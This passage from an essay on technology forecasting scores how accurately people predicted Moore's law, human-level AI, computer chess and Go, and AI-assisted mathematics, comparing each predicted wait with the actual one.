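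Later forecasts gave dates. In April 2005 Moore told the magazine *Techworld* that the industry had "another 10 to 20 years" before it reached a fundamental limit, since transistors were approaching the size of atoms. In August 2013 Robert Colwell, formerly Intel's chief architect for several Pentium processors, picked 2020 as the earliest date for the end of Moore's law, though he said somebody could talk him into 2022. He expected cost, more than physics, to end it. In 2015 Moore told *IEEE Spectrum* that he saw the law dying "in the next decade or so". The last *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, published in 2016, forecast that companies would stop shrinking the transistors in processors after 2021.

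The accuracy of these forecasts depends on what counts as the end of Moore's law. Chips are still shrinking. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, although the name does not refer to the size of any part of the chip, and has planned a further generation for 2028. By TSMC's own figures, the new process fits only about 15% more transistors into a given area than its predecessor of two years earlier. At that rate, a doubling would take ten years. Bigger gains now come from joining pieces of silicon together. Nvidia's Rubin chip of 2026 has 336 billion transistors, but its two main pieces hold at most 168 billion each, so the count per piece has doubled about once in the four years since the H100. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that the doubling time was close to three years.

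| Forecast | Date given for the end | If the end means slower than doubling every two years | If the end means no more shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 2005 | 2015 to 2025 | within the range | too early |
| Colwell, 2013 | 2020 to 2022 | about right | too early |
| Moore, 2015 | about 2025 | about right, perhaps late | too early |
| Industry roadmap, 2016 | 2021 | not what it forecast | too early |

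Moore's 2005 forecast was about a physical limit, so the stricter column is fairer to him, and his wait ratio is at most 0.46 to 0.92. Colwell's forecast was about the economics of doubling, and he deserves credit for a narrow range that was nearly right. By 2013 he could see costs rising and the steps left on the roadmap, whereas Mead in 1972 was calculating limits for machines that were decades away.

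### Licklider's timetable

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, argued in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March 1960, that people would soon think through problems together with a computer, asking it questions and getting answers at once. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as looking things up and plotting graphs. Licklider looked for work that a computer could take over if people could talk to it directly, whereas Hartree counted the calculations scientists already wanted done.

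Licklider based his timetable on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military problem-solving on their own until 1980. He wrote that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Researchers had built the first versions by 1963. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, several people could use one computer at the same time from separate terminals, and Ivan Sutherland had written a program that let an engineer draw on a screen while the computer kept the lines straight. If these versions count as the partnership he forecast, the wait ratio is about 1.7. It is 0.25 or less if the partnership had to reach most office workers, who had nothing similar until personal computers spread in the 1980s. Licklider also helped bring about what he forecast, because from October 1962 he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of this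 research.

The Air Force group's date for machines working alone was too early, but Licklider had not relied on it. He wrote that the fifteen years of partnership between people and computers "may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to be useful as a timing forecast, but his advice to start building interactive computers at once was sound whether the partnership lasted 10 years or 500.

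## The founders of artificial intelligence, 1950 to 1973

Unlike Licklider, several of the people trying to build thinking machines named a date for their arrival. The field took its name from a proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop, held in 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They thought ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, had already published the first well-known forecast.

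### Turing's two estimates

In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with about $10^9$ binary digits of memory to play the game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per ..." of identifying the machine after five minutes. This is a modest standard, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

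Turing estimated the memory figure from published guesses for the storage capacity of the brain, which ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that higher thinking used only a small part of that capacity. He thought engineers could already build a memory of $10^7$ digits, so they needed a hundredfold improvement to reach his figure of $10^9$. A typical home computer in 2000 had 64 to 128 megabytes of working memory, or about 0.5 to 1.1 billion binary digits. The largest machines had passed a billion in the 1980s, so if anything he was too cautious.

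Turing expected the programming to be harder than the engineering. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years would produce

$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, enough to fill the memory. The fifty years went into this sum and did not come out of it, so it is no evidence for the date. Turing hoped to find a quicker way, such as programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

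No program came close by 2000. In a contest at Dartmouth that year, judges were right about nine times in ten after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges in London. That just meets Turing's figure, but many researchers thought the disguise made the test too easy. A much clearer result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute games, each with a person and a machine. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's wait ratio is 0.78 if the 2014 chatbot counts and 0.67 if it does not.

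Turing gave a much longer estimate in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the test with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. His earlier prediction of the five-minute result for around 2000 should be scored separately. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* concludes that he never predicted a machine would pass his test around then, which is true only of a full pass.

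The 1952 test was harder. According to a summary of the published transcript, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaced the single interrogator. Each jury had to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. The passages that survive in most accounts include no five-minute limit, and Turing allowed the jurors to ask anything.

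Fooling three people in ten for five minutes is much easier than that, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask anything they liked, and the machine had a better than even chance of passing as human. If their experiment counts, Turing's second forecast has a wait ratio of at least 1.4, and he was too optimistic in 1950 and too pessimistic fifteen months later. If five minutes with untrained interrogators is too weak a test, the second forecast stays open until 2052.

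### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a speech on behalf of both men at a banquet in Pittsburgh. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions, each meant to come true within ten years, by November 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

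The first was that a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". In 1967 the best programs played at the level of ordinary club members. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until May 1997. The actual wait was 39½ years, so the wait ratio is 0.25.

The second forecast was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". No computer had done so by 1967. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s. That would give a ratio of 0.26, but a human had proposed the conjecture, so EQP did only half of what Simon and Newell had forecast. If the computer must also come up with the theorem, the date moves into the 2020s and the ratio falls to about 0.15.

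The third forecast was that a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon said in the speech that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. Critics had not accepted any computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value by 1967. The forecast set no threshold for how many critics had to agree, so nobody can date its success. By the 1990s, a program by the composer David Cope was writing imitations of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own work.

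The fourth prediction was that psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or at least as qualitative statements about such programs. Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing in the 1960s, but most of their theories have never taken either form. The wait ratio is at most 0.14.

Simon also told his audience, without giving a date, that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had tackled.

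Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, replied sarcastically to the speech in March 1958. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes his advice to anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time: "Never make negative predictions." This advice works for forecasts without a deadline, like the hopeful half of Clarke's law, but Simon and Newell had given theirs a deadline.

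All four predictions failed as timing forecasts, but Simon still defended them forty years later. When a philosopher asked him for a reference, he replied that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He may have meant that they pointed researchers to the right problems.

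### Why the first programs were so encouraging

Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had built the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* records that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried, and that one of its proofs was more elegant than the published one. Other programs of the time could tell an O from an A, play a fair game of draughts, or design small electric motors to a customer's specifications.

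These programs worked on small problems, and the difficulty of a search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a program looking for a proof has $b$ possible moves at each step and the proof takes $d$ steps. The number of sequences it may have to consider is

$$b^d$$

If each step of a proof allows ten possible moves, a five-step proof requires searching at most 100,000 sequences, which a 1950s computer could handle. A twenty-step proof requires searching up to $10^{20}$ sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, and if computers doubled in speed every two years, that speedup would take about twenty years.

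The founders knew about this problem. The Dartmouth proposal discussed the inefficiency of exhaustive search, and Simon and Newell tried to avoid it with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which moves to try first. A good heuristic can cut the effective value of $b$ from ten to two, which reduces the number of sequences in the twenty-step proof to about a million. But researchers had to find new rules for each kind of problem, and the rules that worked for logic did not help with translating Russian.

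The founders also misjudged which tasks were hard. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest that the Dartmouth group relied on human intuition about difficulty. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so there seemed no reason to expect trouble with reading a sentence, which any child can learn. People find seeing and understanding speech easy because their brains do an enormous amount of work without their noticing. Researchers had no way to measure that work until they tried to program it.

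Common sense was similarly easy to overlook. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that to translate "The box was in the pen" correctly, a translator must know that a box can fit inside a child's playpen but not a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammars don't supply that fact, and people know millions like it.

Armstrong and colleagues think a fair-minded observer in 1955 would have trusted the Dartmouth organisers above anybody else, because they had built computers and programs and had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models. But the small memory of computers was already a reason for caution. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, could hold 73,728 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of Turing's lowest estimate for the brain. Anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that it required only a tiny fraction of the brain's capacity.

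### Twenty years, a generation, a century's end

Simon made his best-known forecast in a 1960 essay on the future of the corporation. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the forecast to 1965, when he republished the essay in a book, which moves its deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original wording of many early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the earlier version.

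Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem-solving, and in serving customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats this economic argument as central to Simon's essay.

But comparative advantage concerns cost, and a worker can have it without being better at anything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon was saying that machines would be able to do every job, but that firms would still find it cheaper to give some jobs to people. His claim about ability should therefore be taken literally, and it was wrong. No machine can yet do all the work that people do, and the wait ratio is at most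 0.30. People did keep the jobs he listed, but for most of the time since then they kept them because no machine could do them.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was the only founder who regularly gave ranges and odds. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his estimate was 1978. He argued then that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Raising its intelligence to that of a baby would take much more money, and going from a baby to Newton would take only a little more.

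Good made his most famous forecast in 1965, when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need make". Nobody had built one by the end of the century, but this miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who claimed a probability of just over 50%. In 1970 Good estimated a date of about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine existed at the end of 2026, twenty-two years after the end of that range.

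Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date from 1979 to 1994. His forecast therefore went from 20 years ahead to 24, although the 1970 forecast was for a more ambitious machine.

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". No machine had done so when he died in January 2016, but he had said only that it might happen. He was more confident in a 1967 book. "Within a generation, I am convinced," he wrote, few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

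If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky was forecasting the 1990s. Some people would say that the AI systems of the mid-2020s reach most compartments of intellect. Even if they are right, the wait was nearly sixty years, so the ratio of his forecast to the actual wait is 0.4 to 0.5 at best.

### A quotation Minsky denied

A much shorter forecast is attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months its powers would be "incalculable".

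Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal that nobody seems to have found since. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations in Darrach's article were imaginary or badly out of context. He added that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team had not demonstrated anything to him.

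Muehlhauser lists mistakes by Darrach that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

However, Minsky gave his account of what he believed in 1970 decades later. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record of him endorsing that view is from 1981, and the view is hard to reconcile with his 1967 forecast of a "generation". He may have said something optimistic that Darrach exaggerated. The quotation is too doubtful to score, and anyone who repeats it should mention the denial.

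Darrach also reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was hopeful and said "give us 15 years". Those remarks come from the same article, so they should be read with the same caution.

### What the rest of the field expected

Shannon, the founder of information theory, was probably more eminent than any of the optimists. He had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by the early 1960s his forecasts were much more cautious. He told a panel in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single one had a simple job. In 1963 he wrote that attempts to imitate the brain's nerve cells had "a long-range future", but that he did not expect spectacular results in the next decade or two. Such networks first outclassed other methods of recognising images in 2012. He thought machines cleverer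 than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, opened his lecture to the same panel by saying that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false". Minsky doubted that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, but he said it was still possible. (A 2015 smartphone was about three million times faster than a 704.) He also offered to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who died in 2002, called these "nice bets" but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see them settled.

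The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll that the Edinburgh computer scientist Donald Michie reported in the *Nature* paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers to reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's rounded figures, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

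The fifty years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the respondents did not seem especially optimistic, even though they had seen far fewer disappointments than later researchers. However, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish how the respondents were chosen or whether Michie ran the poll himself, and nobody asked the respondents how confident they were.

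| Forecast | Predicted wait | Wait so far, or actual wait | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: success in a five-minute game | about 50 years | 64 or 75 years | 0.78 or 0.67 |
| Turing, 1952: some chance with no questions barred | at least 100 years | 73 years, if the 2025 test counts | at least 1.4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 years | 39½ years | 0.25 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 20 years | 66 years, not reached | at most 0.30 |
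| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | up to 35 years | 61 years, not reached | at most 0.57 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | 25 to 30 years | about 59 years, arguably not reached | at most 0.42 to 0.51 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 14 to 34 years | 56 years, not reached | at most 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Michie's poll, 1972: the middle respondent | 20 to 50 years | 54 years, arguably not reached | at most 0.37 to 0.93 |

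The famous optimists were therefore more hopeful than most of their colleagues, but about a quarter of the poll's respondents agreed with them. The comparison slightly favors the colleagues, because by 1972 they had seen Simon and Newell's deadline pass. Good made his forecast only two years before the poll, so he is the fairest comparison. His central estimate was 24 years, while nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait longer than 20.

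Published forecasts are also a biased sample of what early AI researchers expected. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers gave no timetable, and researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish one. By his count, only five of the individual forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's database of dated AI forecasts, presented in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), come from the earliest AI scientists.

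The need for funding gave optimistic researchers a reason to voice their views. Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory after Minsky, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, wrote the most thorough early attack on the optimists. RAND published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965, and he expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He wrote that researchers repeatedly had an early success, made grand claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and gave up. He thought this would keep happening because people do not think by following explicit rules. He argued that they notice what matters in a situation without considering everything else, and use context to interpret ambiguous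 sentences.

Most AI researchers ignored Dreyfus's report or misdescribed it. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also call his predictions very prescient. They find it awkward that an outsider did so much better than the Dartmouth group, since anyone choosing between them by credentials would have picked the Dartmouth group.

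Dreyfus's broader claims have failed. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when his argument showed only that a computer following hand-written rules could not. Clarke had found the same mistake in Babbage's biographer, who went from "with present means" to "never". Neural networks, which learn from examples, run on ordinary digital computers and can now translate languages and handle ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus also argued in 1972 that a machine would need something like a human body to acquire common sense, but language models have learned a great deal of it from text.

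Dreyfus had mocked the chess programs of 1965 for playing badly, and he was embarrassed in 1967 when he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt. He protested, correctly, that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. He was also right that a champion program was a long way off. He gave no dates, so no wait ratio can be calculated for him.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics, to assess the field. The council published his survey in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report*, with replies from four scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found that no part of AI had delivered what its researchers had promised, and he mainly blamed the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program had to search. He mentioned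 that respected scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000, predictions he rightly did not believe.

Lighthill was also an eminent scientist judging a field he had never worked in. In a televised debate that summer with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. He described existing programs accurately, but he had no better basis than the optimists for predicting what later methods would do. The British government used his report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

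### McCarthy's five to 500 years

McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", eventually gave the widest range of all. By 1972 he was saying that nobody knew how long it would take to make programs more intelligent than people, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. In a 1977 article, he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and added, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years." The article is the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for the famous phrase about Einsteins. A year later McCarthy gave the same range for domestic robots.

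The range runs from 1982 to 2477, so almost any date would fall within it. McCarthy gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether he thought 20 years was more likely than 400. The part about Einsteins is more informative. McCarthy thought the missing ingredient was new ideas, and he had no way to estimate when somebody would have them. If it had been money and effort, a planner could have drawn up a schedule like the ones for fusion in 1976.

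McCarthy had earlier been less cautious. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, McCarthy's longest estimate rose from ten years in 1963 to 500 years in 1977. At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

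## Chess, Go and mathematics

Milestones in chess, Go and mathematics are much less open to dispute than Turing's or Minsky's, because a match has a winner and a computer can check a proof. The early AI researchers expected success at chess far too soon, but most later forecasts about games and mathematics predicted success later than it came.

### The Levy bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the 23-year-old Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game during an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy told him that a computer program would be able to beat him within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and Donald Michie took half of McCarthy's side. Levy was then earning £895 a year, according to *The History of Computer Chess*. For McCarthy and Michie to win, a program had to beat Levy in a tournament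 match. Two more AI researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later joined their side, which more than doubled the stakes.

In the decisive match, played in Toronto in August and September 1978, Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ to 1½. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki did not, according to a letter Levy wrote to a computer-chess newsletter, reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. Levy finally lost a match in 1989, by 4–0, to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. The wait was 21 years, so McCarthy's wait ratio is about 0.48.

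Levy had the easier side of the bet, since he only had to say "not within ten years" and then play well. But he also knew how weak the programs were compared with him, while McCarthy admitted that he was not a strong player himself. Later measurements show how large the gap was. By 1967 the best program had reached the level of an average tournament player, who has a rating of about 1,500. Levy's was roughly 2,300. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, report that looking one half-move further ahead added about 200 points to a program's rating and required it to examine about six times as many positions. Gaining 800 points therefore took about

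$$6^{800/200} = 6^4 \approx 1{,}300$$

times as much searching. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that would take 21 years, until about 1988. Ten years of doubling would have raised the best program only to about 1,900, and in fact the Northwestern University program that Levy played passed 2,000 in 1979. The close fit is partly luck, because the software improved too, and nobody could have done this sum in 1968, before programmers had measured the effect of searching deeper.

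Levy's advantage did not last beyond the ten years. In 1973 he wrote that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* contrasts this with a 1979 interview in which he had completely changed his mind. In 1986 he extended the trend in programs' ratings and got 1994 as the date for a program of world-champion strength, which was three years too early. When asked for his own estimate in 1989, he said 2014, which was 17 years too late.

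Levy also lost a bet when programmers changed their method. In the mid-1970s he was sure that computers could not master the ending in which a rook and pawn face a rook. He won $100 from one team of programmers, then bet the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov a case of Scotch in 1977 and lost about a year later. Levy was thinking of programs that search forward from the position on the board. A computer can instead work backward from every finished position, store the result of each position in a table, and look up the right move.

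### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Strong players were not generally reliable forecasters. On Moscow television in 1963, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh said that in about 35 years scientists would have a machine that could compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said that a machine could not play better chess than a man. In *Chess and Computers*, Winter traces both remarks to a British magazine from April 1963 and quotes Smyslov's admission in 2004 that "the computer can outdo anyone now".

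Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, made one of the worst forecasts. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Kasparov had predicted a wait of at least 12 years, so the ratio of predicted to actual time is at least 14. In 1989 he told a French magazine, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!"

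That year Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn collected estimates from 43 computer scientists and strong players at the world computer championship in Edmonton. A user named Jay Whitley posted the results in an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). The average answer, excluding anyone who said "never", was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Thought's chip, said 1994. *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a New Zealand newspaper column of February 1989, reported that Hans Berliner, who had built a rival machine, expected a successor to Deep Thought to be stronger than Kasparov within three years.

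Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program that had won the 1986 world computer championship, forecast 2000 in the survey but changed this to 2010–2020 in the 1993 discussion. He had spent a couple of years on one problem, the passed pawn that no other pawn protects. A human can usually tell whether such a pawn will win the game or be captured, but his program could not search deeply enough to find out. Hyatt understood the difficulty very well, but he was wrong to think that a machine had to solve it before it could beat Kasparov. Niels Bohr had also become more pessimistic as he studied a problem. In 1936 he thought atomic energy more remote the more he learned about nuclear reactions.

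Hsu's team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. Kasparov beat it in Philadelphia in February 1996, but it won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, three decades after Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast had expired. The ratio is 1.4 for the survey's median and about 0.6 for Hsu's own answer.

After the six-game match, Levy (1997) judged that Deep Blue was one of the four best players in the world, but not clearly stronger than Kasparov. There was little doubt that computers were stronger by 2006, when a program running on an ordinary computer beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik. If the milestone is clear superiority, the survey's average of 2005 was almost exactly right.

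### A hundred years for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 moves, compared with about 38 in chess. Chess programs discard many lines without examining them, which at best cuts the number of moves to consider to about its square root, or 6 in chess and 16 in Go. Even then, looking four half-moves further ahead takes about 1,300 times as much work in chess and more than 60,000 times as much in Go. A chess program can also count pieces to estimate who is ahead. Go programs had no quick way to do this, because whether a group of stones survives may depend on stones on the far side of the board.

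Two months after Kasparov's defeat in 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", for computers to win at Go. The reporter recalled the interview in a 2016 article, which the *Deccan Herald* reprinted. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told the same newspaper that year that brute-force searching was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to play smart, like a person.

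In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom found a way around part of the problem. His program judged a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins, then spent more time on the moves that did well. Within a few years, programs using this method could beat professionals who gave them a large head start. Hsu forecast in 2007 that a machine would defeat the best humans within about ten years. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat professionals in 2013 and 2014 with a head start of four stones. In 2014 a journalist asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

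About a year and a half later, in October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

AlphaGo combined Coulom's kind of search with deep neural networks, as Scientific American reported when DeepMind announced the first win. One network was trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict the next move, so the program could ignore most of the 250 possible moves. That network then improved by playing versions of itself. Another network learned from those self-play games to estimate who was winning, a judgment nobody had managed to write down as a set of rules. Fotland had been right that search alone would not be enough.

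Coulom had good reason to forecast ten years. The strongest programs needed a four-stone handicap in 2012 and still needed the same handicap in 2014. He had invented half of the winning method, but the other half came mainly from image-recognition research, where neural networks had begun to beat other methods in 2012. Hsu's forecast has a ratio of about 1.2, the best of the Go forecasts, although he had expected success to come from faster searching.

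### What mathematicians expected

Few mathematicians predicted when computers would overtake them. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, who had won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, did so as early as 2000. In an essay on whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, he expected computers to be better than people at proving theorems by then. If computers reach that level in the late 2020s, his forecast will be correct, but he will have allowed almost four times as long as they needed.

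Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, made the best forecast. In 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he was right. Many mathematicians now work this way, though whether AI is a "reliable" co-author is debatable.

Tao was more cautious after trying the models of 2024. That September he compared working with one to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (Nicholson, *Terence Tao*, 2026). A month later he told *The Atlantic* that AI would help mathematicians with their own ideas but would not be a creative collaborator, at least in the near future (interview reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association, *Tao on AI*, 2024).

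In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of about 300 problems that can take an expert hours or days to solve. The best models solved about 2% of them. Gowers thought the models of the time were far from solving even one of the hardest problems. Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. He told Epoch AI in an interview that one reason was that models could not learn from a failed attempt. Mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so a model's training data contained few of the mistakes that students learn from.

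A new OpenAI model raised the score to about 24% within weeks. The score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). If "several years" means at least three, Tao's ratio is at least 1.6.

The scores are open to some doubt. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI also found and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which raised every model's score, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Neither OpenAI's involvement nor the corrections could account for most of a rise from 2% to 94%.

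In March 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not independently write mathematics papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost similar to that of human experts. Those odds made sense for him only if he thought AI had at most a 25% chance of doing so. Less than a year later, he wrote that he expected to lose.

### The Riemann hypothesis

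In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, which would show how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Around 1920 David Hilbert, perhaps the most eminent mathematician alive, told an audience in Göttingen that he might live to see a proof. He said the youngest people there might live to see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, but nobody in the hall would see a proof that $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience. The transcendence of $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ was proved in 1930, Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 and Riemann's hypothesis in 2026, the reverse of the order Hilbert expected.

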